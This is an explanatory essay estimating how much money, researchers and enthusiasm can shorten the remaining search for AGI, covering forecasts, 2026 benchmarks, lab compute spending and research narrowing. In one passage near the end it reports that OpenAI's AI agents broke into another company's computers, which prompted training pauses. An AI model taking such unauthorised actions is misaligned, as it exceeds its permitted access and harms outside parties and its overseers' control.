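# Whether investment and enthusiasm can shorten the search for AGI, and how the remaining search is estimated

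## What is being searched for, and whether a search remains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Most of the companies trying to build it start from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict the next fragment, and after each guess a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. Developers then use people's ratings to train the text predictor to act as a chatbot. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and a reward strengthens whatever led to a right answer. RL trains the model to reason through many intermediate steps, mostly in mathematics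 and programming, where a computer can check the result.

Much of the recent progress has come from scaling, which means making the same kind of network larger and training it with more data and more compute (computing power). As compute grows, prediction error falls along a smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law. Architecture, which is separate from scale, is the plan of which numbers in the network feed into which. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, an architecture from 2017. Many earlier language networks read a text in order and compressed what they had read into a memory of fixed size. In a transformer, each new fragment can draw directly on every earlier fragment within a long window, so the network does not have to select in advance what to keep for later.

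If scaling and tuning LLMs will produce AGI, only engineering and spending remain. If not, someone has to find a new architecture, here meaning a design or learning method that more scaling and tuning of today's LLMs would not lead to.

### Years left as a quotient

How long that takes depends on two quantities:

years left = remaining search / search rate

Remaining search is the research effort still needed to find a sufficient design, measured in years of work at a fixed rate, such as the 2026 rate. The search rate is how much of that effort researchers complete in a calendar year, so the 2026 rate is 1. Suppose the remaining search is 12 years. Researchers would find the design in 12 years if the rate stayed at 1, or in 8 years if an influx of money and recruits held it at 1.5. The ratio of the two rates, 1.5, is the speedup, and here it saves four years. The same speedup saves one year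 if the remaining search is 3 years, and nothing if it is zero. When the rate changes from year to year, the search ends once the yearly amounts add up to the remaining search. For example, yearly rates of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 complete a remaining search of seven years in four.

Nobody can directly observe how much of the search remains, and luck plays a part in any search, so forecasters often work with an annual chance of success instead. A design also takes time to build after it is found. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on it. He expects a successor to the transformer to need less time, because most of those years went into scaling up and the large computers now exist.

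### How new is "fundamentally new"?

Alexander treats the history of AI as a family tree and asks how recent the common ancestor of LLMs and AGI will be. His landmarks run from neural networks (1950s) and the multi-layer perceptron (1967) through modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers (2010), and the transformer (2017) to chatbots (2022) and chain-of-thought reasoning (2024). A shallow change would keep the transformer and add something, such as a way to keep learning after release. A deeper change would drop the transformer but keep deep learning. The deepest would replace deep learning or combine it with something different, such as the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. Alexander doubts that AGI requires this deepest change. He reasons that the brain is a generally intelligent neural network, and that deep learning looks like a fair way to imitate the brain's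 learning on a computer.

How much today's work shortens the search depends on how far back the path to AGI splits from current methods. A technique that makes transformers cheaper to train shortens the search if AGI turns out to be a modified transformer, but helps much less if the path splits off before transformers.

It is also unclear whether a change of this kind comes from one discovery or many small ones. Commenters debated this below *A Bear Case* (2025), an essay sceptical of LLMs by Thane Ruthenis, who works on the theory of agents. Ruthenis held that big advances usually come from outside the leading line of technology, just as the car did not come from improving horses. Thomas Kwa replied that the transformer was the product of several separate inventions, and that language models' prediction error over time shows basically no break where the transformer appears. Another example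 in the thread was a contest whose participants cut the training time of a small language model fifteenfold with 21 distinct improvements. Ruthenis answered that performance can be continuous even when design is not. A new approach tends to start out bad, and people adopt it about when it overtakes the old one, so performance looks smooth although the design has changed. He seems right about that much, and it weakens a common argument based on steadily rising scores. Scores can rise steadily through a change of architecture, so the rise alone cannot prove that no new idea was needed.

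### Engineering, a missing idea, or many

The most radical claim about the remaining search is that it ended some time ago. In a comment in *Nature*, excerpted in *Well, That Happened Fast*, a group of writers define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do, and conclude that current LLMs have it to the extent that individual humans do. The comparison with individuals matters because any one person is bad at most specialist work, so a system can match a person's breadth and still be unable to replace the best worker in virtually any job.

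A more common view is that AGI does not exist yet but needs no deep new idea. One commenter on Ruthenis's essay gave a theoretical reason: a model that can write out its intermediate steps can in principle carry out nearly any computation, so RL on such chains of reasoning amounts to a search through programs, starting from human patterns of thought. On this argument, only the scale at which this works is uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, gave a practical reason. He argued that a model that learns to prove theorems requiring months of exploration must also learn which intermediate results are worth having, even though nobody can reward that sense directly. He expected developers to keep lengthening the practice problems gradually.

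Ruthenis thinks this will fail, and his reasons make up the best-developed case for a missing idea. In his view, an LLM is competent only at problems whose solutions occur in its training data and at problems very close to those. It may therefore manage only one of two tasks that are so alike that any person who can do one can do the other. As a project grows, its details become less like any pattern the model has learned, and the model loses track of the work. He thinks RL does not fix this, for two reasons. First, a machine can check whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Second, a reward can only strengthen a successful line of reasoning that the model already produces occasionally, and on a hard enough problem it never produces one. He does not think that many insights are missing, and he allows that a slight change to the LLM architecture might be enough.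 His rough guess was that it would take 5 to 15 years.

Better-known researchers hold versions of this conclusion. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects the first AGI to come from within deep learning but not from LLMs. He still rejected LLMs in September 2026, when Alliancy's "For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence" reported him calling them "not a viable path". The psychologist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. In an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* (2025), Marcus said that basic insights are lacking and gave a timeline of 8 to 15 years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that AI was back in an "age of wonder and discovery" after a decade of scaling. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* points out that he was by then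 running a company with far less money than its rivals, which gave him an interest in saying so.

A dilemma from *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) best shows what the missing idea might be. AI laboratories pay a supply chain of firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. The dilemma is that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and AGI is not close if they won't. This is a little too neat, since the practice could pay for itself in the meantime or help to build the learner that replaces it. But it does identify learning on the job as something every office worker can do and a model with fixed weights cannot do in the same way.

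Others think the list is long. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* names six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It claims that LLMs have made no progress on any of them. The length of the remaining search depends a good deal on whether such problems can be worked on in parallel. If each takes five years, six groups working at the same time could finish in five years, but the search would take thirty if each solution depended on the one before. People who expect a long wait tend to assume the problems must be solved in sequence, because they think deep ideas about intelligence build on one another and few people are equipped to have them. They also distrust the feeling that nothing stands in the way any more, because someone can see no obstacle to AGI and still have no design for it.

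### The scores of 2026

Any of these positions has to account for how much two benchmarks moved in 2026. One of them, ARC-AGI-3 from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, places a system in small interactive environments, much like video games without instructions, all of which people can solve. At its release in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new flagship model. This is the score to compare with the March result, because it comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

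FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Between the two scores, Epoch corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but corrections of that size cannot account for the difference.

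A high score refutes the claim that current systems cannot find their way in an unfamiliar game. After ARC-AGI-3, the claim that LLMs have made no progress on generalization looks very hard to maintain. A low score proves less than sceptics used to think. In March, a reader could have taken the score of 0.50% as a sign of a missing idea, but more than half of the gap closed within six months.

High scores do not show that nothing is missing, though. People have often thought that a task required general intelligence, with chess as the standard example, and then watched a narrow program do it. Outsiders also cannot tell from a score whether the developer achieved it through more scale, long practice on similar games or a new idea. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses, for example, can be read in two ways. One reading is that better software around an unchanged model was enough to gain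 those points, as one would expect if only engineering remained. Ruthenis had already argued for the opposite reading in 2025, saying that if the models had real generality, nobody would need to build them so many supports. The size of the gap is not enough to tell which reading is right, and a good test would be whether the next models need less support.

Both benchmarks also consist of tasks with a clear end and answers that are easy to mark. They barely test continual learning or data efficiency. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), a podcast episode recorded in July, Rob Wiblin counted the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Attempts to measure this gap are still odd experiments, such as simulated vending machines and a real café where an AI manager deals with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

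### How Ruthenis's predictions have fared

Ruthenis's essay of March 5, 2025 made some predictions specific enough to check. He expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. That prediction went untested because he meant a model with vastly more compute, and the GPT-5 that OpenAI released was, as Mowshowitz stressed, smaller than GPT-4.5. Ruthenis gets some credit, since he had guessed that OpenAI would use the name for something else, and Mowshowitz granted that enlarging models had become less attractive relative to other methods because of its cost. Ruthenis's forecast that GPT-6 would bring nothing "paradigm-shifting" is also untested, because he used that name for a model at roughly 10,000 times an earlier one's scale, not for whatever OpenAI might sell as GPT-6.

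In the comments, a reader asked him for the easiest problems he was 95% sure AI would not solve by the end of 2025. He named three: suggesting useful and non-obvious directions for his own research, playing games like Pokémon competently without having trained on them, and no longer falling for a whole class of silly tricks, such as counting the letters in "strawberry" or answering a well-known riddle with one detail changed. He then lowered his confidence to 76%, because he thought his general view had only an 80% chance of being right. Only he can judge the research suggestions. He was still right about riddles in September 2025, when Mowshowitz conceded that GPT-5 failed on altered ones and asked why anybody should care. The ARC-AGI-3 score of March 2026 suggests he was right about games for 2025. By September 2026, the same benchmark suggested that this limit had been temporary, unless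 the developers had trained on similar games.

His forecast has held up least well in mathematics. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 and thought little of it as a test, but Tier 4 did not exist when he wrote. He also expected that longer chains of reasoning would not lead to "math being solved", and said that if they did, the rest of his predictions might be void. A perfect score on 43 problems is much closer to solving math than his essay would lead one to expect. It still falls short, since other people posed the problems, and his distinction between proving a statement and knowing which statements matter still applies.

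Ruthenis's expectation that rival views would lose their plausibility by the end of 2025 fared worst, at least as a guide to what other people would think. After a sceptical 2025, many experts began in early 2026 to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, for example, nearly doubled its probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, to a little under 30%, because of AIs' performance on very large software tasks that are easy to check and need few novel ideas. That is a striking advance on the kind of task where Ruthenis had said RL would work, though he expected less of it.

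Ruthenis's forecast for the 2030s, that LLMs will be useful tools and that AGI will come from a different approach, can't be checked yet. When readers asked what would change his mind before then, his examples included models solving novel problems with large programs of their own, and competent people taking direction from models about what to research. One reader objected that this amounted to waiting for AGI and then admitting it, and Ruthenis called the complaint valid. Another commenter defended him, arguing that systems without general intelligence keep succeeding at tasks that once seemed to require it, so the remaining tests are bound to be close to AGI itself. If so, we may not learn whether any search remains until shortly before AGI arrives, and anyone estimating the search now has to give some weight to both possibilities.

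## How money and enthusiasm turn into research

Money can only raise the search rate, by paying for researchers and the computing power they use, and cannot change how much of the search remains. Spending on data centers is public, because the large listed companies that build them report the cost every quarter. Figures are scarcer for the later steps in turning that money into research, and almost none exist for the last step, trying out a design that is not a language model.

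### From data centers to experiments

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the largest operators of data centers, at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is 84% more than a year earlier. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lasting assets, in this case mostly chips and the buildings that house them. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. Microsoft recently lowered its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Its chief financial officer said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

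Epoch AI estimates that frontier AI probably accounts for less than half of all AI compute. Companies also use the same kinds of chips to select advertisements and recommend videos, and thousands of other firms rent them. Still, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic, which makes Claude, spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

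Anthropic's accounts give the best view of what a laboratory does with its compute. The company published them in October 2026 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used them to estimate this division:

| Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
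|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last row grew from about half of the total to about two thirds, even though revenue rose fourteenfold that year. The division is uncertain because Anthropic runs everything on one shared pool of machines and does not disclose how it allocates the cost. "Internal use" also includes employees' everyday work with Claude. Not every laboratory shows the same trend. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's website, contains a guess that the share OpenAI devotes to answering users' requests has risen from about a quarter in 2024 to half or more.

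Most research compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it paid for final training runs. The other 90% paid for smaller trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI did not release. Epoch reached this figure by subtracting its own estimates of what the final runs cost from press reports of OpenAI's total spending, so it does not show how much of the work was fundamental. A thousand experiments on the best mixture of training texts and an attempt to replace the transformer would both count as research here.

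Two incentives probably keep research into new methods small. A laboratory with very large training runs loses a lot when an untested method fails at full scale, so it tends to prefer methods that have already worked. Exploration also costs much more than the final run, so a competitor who learns which method won can copy the result for a fraction of the price, without paying for the first company's failed attempts.

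By a rough calculation, very little of each data-center dollar may reach the search for new architectures. If half of the dollar serves the frontier laboratories, which is generous if Epoch is right, then at Anthropic's proportions two thirds of that half, or 33 cents, goes to training, research and internal use. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, nine tenths of the 33 cents, or about 30 cents, goes to something other than final training runs. No laboratory publishes the share for new architectures. If it is 5% of the 30 cents, the search receives 1.5 cents of the original dollar, and if it is 1%, 0.3 cents. On $730 billion, that is about $11 billion or $2 billion. Either would be a lot of money by the standards of earlier AI research.

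### Higher pay and dearer chips

When the things that research needs are scarce, some of any increase in spending goes to higher prices instead of more research. Most spending on research and development in the 1990s was pay, and the number of trained scientists and engineers changes slowly. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee used American survey data on wages to show that increases in federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defense such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research federal spending produces might be 30 to 50% too high. The higher wages also made research more expensive for firms that received no government money.

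How much extra spending increases the number of researchers depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which that number rises when pay rises by 1%. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and total spending on researchers doubles. Pay then rises by 59% and the number of researchers by 26%, since 1.59 times 1.26 is about 2. With an elasticity of 1, both rise by 41%. The elasticity is low in the first years of a boom, when employers mostly compete for people who are already trained, and it rises as newcomers finish their training.

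AI pay since 2025 looks like the early stage of this process. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. An offer like that moves a researcher between companies but adds nobody to the field. At Anthropic, employees' outstanding stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, were worth $98.2 billion in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Divided evenly among the 5,300 people who worked there in September, that would be about $18.5 million each, though the real distribution is surely very uneven. Most of this wealth comes from the rise in the share price, so it doesn't measure what the company had to offer to recruit people, but it affects what a rival would have to offer to hire them away and lets some of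 them retire or fund their own research.

Goolsbee's estimate does not apply directly to AI laboratories, because they spend so much on machines. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, which puts Anthropic's operating costs at about $17 billion. Slightly more than half of that went to compute, and the rest covered pay, marketing, fees to sales partners and everything else. Salary inflation therefore wastes a smaller share of the budget than it would at a traditional research institute.

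Compute has become scarce as well. Spot prices, the prices for renting chips at short notice, have risen more than 40% since a low in February 2026, according to the post on Patel's website. A fixed budget now buys about 29% less compute than it did then. Large customers who need security and guaranteed capacity pay even more. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 advanced chips, or about $11 per chip per hour, roughly twice the spot price. Better AI might make the shortage worse, according to the post. If a single chip could run the equivalent of a human software engineer, companies would pay over $250,000 a year to rent it, about 15 times the current price. Research would then have to compete with a very profitable use of the same chips.

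Over several years, chip makers increase the amount of computation each dollar buys, so the 2026 price rise does not cancel out the boom. But during a shortage, spending grows faster than the number of experiments. Anthropic's fourfold annual growth is measured in dollars, and part of the increase went to higher prices for the same chips.

It also takes a lot of money to change what scientists work on. *The Elasticity of Science* (Kyle Myers, 2020) examined US National Institutes of Health grants reserved for particular topics and compared those topics with the applicants' earlier work. Researchers needed the prospect of a substantial sum to move even slightly away from their usual subject, probably because moving means giving up expertise, equipment and contacts. The scientists who pursued these grants also tended to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost of attracting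 them. Myers studied biomedical scientists, who often need years to build up a laboratory. Machine-learning researchers can switch projects more easily, but someone who has spent a decade improving language models still has a good deal to lose by leaving them.

### How many people are searching

Nobody has a reliable count of the people looking for new AI designs. The closest available figures are the laboratories' staff numbers, which also include salespeople and lawyers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025. Anthropic had about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 30, 2026, as IBTimes UK reports. Its staff grew about 2.7 times a year while its spending on compute grew about four times a year, so the amount of compute per employee, measured in dollars, rose each year.

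The number of papers is another indirect measure. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, more than twice the roughly 9,500 it received in 2020. This growth somewhat overstates the increase in research, because language models have made papers easier to write and people often resubmit rejected ones. The count also leaves out work that the companies keep secret. But it covers the whole field, including universities, and it has grown much more slowly than the leading laboratories, so those laboratories must have drawn many of their recruits from elsewhere in AI or from neighboring fields such as physics and software engineering.

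Students could eventually enlarge the supply of researchers, but training them takes a long time. A student who chose computer science because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could start in autumn 2023, finish a first degree in 2027 and a doctorate around 2032. These students matter a lot to someone who expects a search of 15 years, but anyone who expects AGI by 2030 can mostly ignore them, apart from those who join a laboratory straight after a first degree.

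The group may not be especially large. In autumn 2025 the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, surveyed its members, and a majority reported that undergraduate enrollment had fallen. Some of those students may have moved to new degrees in AI or data science, which departments often count separately. Others probably worried about finding work as programmers. If so, the boom has attracted people to the field by raising the pay of top researchers, but also deterred them by making an ordinary programming career look risky. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, which makes that worry easy to understand.

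The laboratories hope that their models will make up for the shortage of researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If this works, compute would supply some of the research labor as well as the experiments, and laboratories could spend money on more research without waiting for new researchers to be trained.

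### Money for other approaches

Some investors are funding alternatives in case language models are not enough to reach AGI. Yann LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which raised about $1 billion in March 2026, according to press reports. It aims to build world models, systems that learn from video and other sensory data how the world changes and what an action will lead to, so that they can plan. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised about $1.1 billion in its first large round, according to reports in April 2026. Silver wants to build a system that learns from its own experience through reinforcement learning, without first imitating human text.

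Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. The company says it aims to build a safe superintelligence and to sell nothing before then. Sutskever has said that the field needs new ideas but has published little about his own, so outsiders cannot tell how far the company has moved from language models.

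Together these rounds come to about $5 billion. *Race to a Trillion* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026. The four big data-center companies spend $5 billion in a little over two days. These comparisons somewhat overstate the established approach's advantage, because most of the larger sum pays for serving customers and for very large training runs, which a new idea doesn't need at first. The transformer's inventors tested it on eight chips. A billion dollars would pay a few hundred excellent researchers for several years and give them a respectable amount of compute. It probably isn't enough to show that a new design beats the best language models at full scale, so a startup that found such a design would have to raise much more or sell itself.

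Like startups, the large laboratories can pursue unusual ideas. If they spend even 1% of their exploratory compute on new architectures, that amounts to about $2 billion a year by the rough calculation above. At 5%, they spend more each year than these three companies have raised in total.

*Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) compared American startups that first received venture capital, money from funds that buy shares in young companies, when investors were very active with those that first received it in quieter times. Startups funded in the active periods were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that survived to sell shares on the stock market had higher valuations on the first day, more patents, and more citations to their patents. If investors had only become careless, we would expect more failures without the more valuable successes. The paper's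 explanation is that plentiful money makes investors more willing to try risky and novel projects, because they can count on others to finance the next stage.

This is the most encouraging evidence that a boom pays for exploration, but it comes from many industries, and patents are a poor measure of progress toward AGI. The explanation also depends on startups being able to raise their next round of funding. A startup with a ten-year research plan and three years of funding risks running out of money if investors lose enthusiasm in the fourth year.

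### Investors, students and the public

Enthusiasm in the stock market, in universities and among the public did not move together in 2026. Investors were the most enthusiastic group for most of the year. At least one investment was tied to AGI. Amazon put $50 billion into OpenAI's March round and made $35 billion of it conditional on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching AGI, according to *Race to a Trillion*. By October, investors had become nervous. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day after reporting its quarterly results, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Chittum links the fall partly to a fear that AI is hurting Google's search business.

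Investors can also stay enthusiastic about AI while losing interest in finding anything new. Matt Murphy, a partner at the venture firm Menlo Ventures, argues that current models are good enough for the existing market. According to Inc. Russia, he thinks the economics would not change even if frontier models improved 20–30% more slowly, because a shortage of compute limits sales. Menlo, an early investor in Anthropic, gains if people believe this. But if he is right, the most profitable use of a new chip may be to serve customers with an existing model.

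OpenAI's plans show how exposed research spending is to a downturn. In documents for investors, the company expected to spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028 and to lose $85 billion that year. *Какво се крие зад финансите на OpenAI и Anthropic преди предстоящите IPO-та*, Investor.bg's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, explains that OpenAI calculates its profit both with and without research compute. The company expected a small operating profit in 2026 without that expense, but did not expect to break even before the 2030s with it included. A spokesperson said that OpenAI could reduce its training costs but expects them to earn a strong return. In a downturn, the company could therefore become profitable by cutting the spending that drives the search for AGI.

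The public is much less enthusiastic about AI than investors are. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. This concern evidently has not prevented the heavy use that impresses investors. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026.

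"Public interest" in AI may speed up the search by bringing in revenue, but it may also slow it down through politics. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* notes that new data centers already meet opposition in several countries because of the electricity and water they need. Worried voters can also elect people who restrict training. Alarm about AI may still draw a few more researchers into the field, but many of them choose to work on safety.

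### How long the boom can last

The first limit is money. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon had combined free cash flow (cash left after running costs and investment) of $36.4 billion. A year later it was minus $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. These companies used to pay for data centers out of profits, and now they borrow. Five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, which also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital expenditure could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

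If that estimate is right, spending would grow by roughly 60% in a year. If it kept growing at that rate from $730 billion in 2026, it would reach $4.8 trillion in 2030, about 4% of the world's current annual output of $118 trillion, and $12 trillion in 2032, about 10%. Growth this fast has to stop within a few years unless AI itself makes the world economy much larger. Epoch AI similarly thinks that building compute even faster than now would require dramatic economic changes.

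Growth faces other limits at around the same time. One widely shared forecast from early 2025 predicted that funding and workforce growth would slow between about 2028 and 2032. It estimated that AI chips would use more than 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take more than 40%. Chip factories could make perhaps five times as many AI chips by giving up other products, but making fifty times as many would be very hard. The research workforce also has to keep doubling every one to three years to maintain the pace of progress, because each discovery makes the next one harder. Such growth is hard to sustain. If Anthropic's staff kept growing 2.7-fold a year from September 2026, the company would have about 280,000 employees by September 2030.

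The boom has also used up some one-time advantages. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could redirect that capacity to AI. The text used for training was already on the internet. This helps explain how the world's AI computing capacity could grow a thousandfold after the start of 2022, and why the next thousandfold increase will take longer.

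The 2025 forecast has held up well so far on investment. According to the forecast, investing hundreds of billions of dollars was feasible, even though that exceeded the technology companies' annual profits. The next step, to trillions, would be the difficult one, because it would require AI to be a top military priority or to earn trillions already. The companies reached hundreds of billions by 2026, partly by borrowing, and their negative cash flow suggests that reaching trillions will be much harder. The forecast does not imply that research will then collapse. If spending levels off in 2030, the search would continue at that year's level of effort, still far above that of 2022, but the effort would no longer increase each year. This would not hold if spending fell.

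Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described how a bust could start. A laboratory has to order compute a year or more before it knows its revenue. If he bought $1 trillion of compute for the end of 2027 and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company, he said in an interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*. Even if the company were right about the technology, a sales forecast that was off by one year would be enough to ruin it. Its failure would also hurt Amazon and Google, which would each lose an investment and a customer. Both are among Anthropic's largest shareholders, and Anthropic has promised to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon and about $114.5 billion from Google.

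The same contracts make a sudden stop less likely in the next few years. Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030, and the company must pay for many of them whether or not it uses the machines. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion in cash. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that its quarterly revenue growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, a third of the earlier rate. At that pace, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

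Earlier AI booms had no revenue on this scale. They ended in AI winters, years in which funding and the field's reputation collapsed. The first came in the 1970s. In Britain it followed a 1973 report in which the mathematician James Lighthill found that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised. American defense agencies also cut their support. The second came in the late 1980s, after companies had bought expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules, and found them expensive to maintain. The market for the special computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987. In both cases people had promised more than the methods could deliver, and sceptics of language models expect this to happen again.

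The search continued through the AI winters. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network in 1997, when neural networks were out of fashion, and it became the leading design for language until the transformer. This suggests that a few committed people with little money can find an important architecture. But Hochreiter and Schmidhuber lacked the compute to show how good theirs was, and showing it took more than another decade. A winter after 2030 would be different because the data centers would still be standing, and a researcher with an unpopular idea might rent them cheaply.

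Laboratories can also slow the search on purpose. In the summer of 2026, after its AI agents had broken into another company's computers, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, as it reported in "Path to Astra" (September 2026). Anthropic described a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement-learning work in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026). In September OpenAI announced a broader halt to training and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

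Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so the summer pauses can have delayed the search only slightly. They also applied mainly to large runs and powerful agents, while a new architecture usually starts with small experiments. A long halt across the industry would delay the search more, because it would remove both the compute for testing ideas at scale and the revenue that pays for that compute. Individual laboratories are unlikely to start such a halt alone. Mowshowitz infers from Anthropic's filing that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow its research only if its competitors do the same.

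## Whether a boom widens or narrows the search

More researchers shorten the search for AGI only if some of them work on an approach that can lead to it. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, half of whom work on the leading approach. A boom then makes the field ten times larger, and 850 of the 900 newcomers join the leading approach. The number of people working on it grows eighteenfold, from 50 to 900, while the number working on anything else only doubles, from 50 to 100, and falls from 50% of the field to 10%.

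This makes a large difference to when AGI arrives. Suppose the search would take 12 years at the old staffing levels, whichever approach turns out to be right, and assume generously that doubling the number of researchers doubles its speed. If a variant of the leading approach is enough, the boom cuts the wait to eight months. If AGI needs something else, the wait is still six years. Someone who counted only the total number of researchers would expect a tenfold speedup and a wait of about 14 months.

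The boom would help the search outside the leading approach as long as the share of people working there stayed above 5%, since 5% of 1,000 is the original 50 people. Below 5%, fewer people would be looking elsewhere than without the boom. Critics who say AI research has narrowed often don't specify whether they mean the share or the number. Most available measurements are of shares, and the share can fall while the search speeds up.

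### Why newcomers crowd together

Headcounts also overstate how widely people search if they all try the same things. If 100 newcomers each pick one of 100 equally promising directions at random, some will pick the same one, and the group will cover about 63. If 90 of them instead choose among the same ten fashionable directions, and the other ten choose at random among the rest, the group will cover about 20. A thousand newcomers who split in the same proportions will cover about 70. A large enough boom therefore still widens the search, even though crowding wastes most of the effort.

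New AI researchers probably crowd in this way. They learn from the same courses and papers and compete for the same jobs, most of which consist of scaling up, applying or varying existing ideas. This weakens the popular argument that AGI will come early because the inputs to AI research are growing faster than ever. The argument works only if every necessary input is growing. Compute has grown enormously, but if AGI needs people with original ideas about intelligence, the field may have gained few of them.

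Incentives push researchers toward the same approaches even when they can see this happening. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) reviews several economic models of this. In one by Daron Acemoglu, researchers mostly improve the dominant technology, although everyone would be better off if some of them kept developing an alternative, because whoever does so bears the cost and receives only a small part of the benefit. In a model by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, firms race for whatever pays soonest and neglect research with larger but later benefits.

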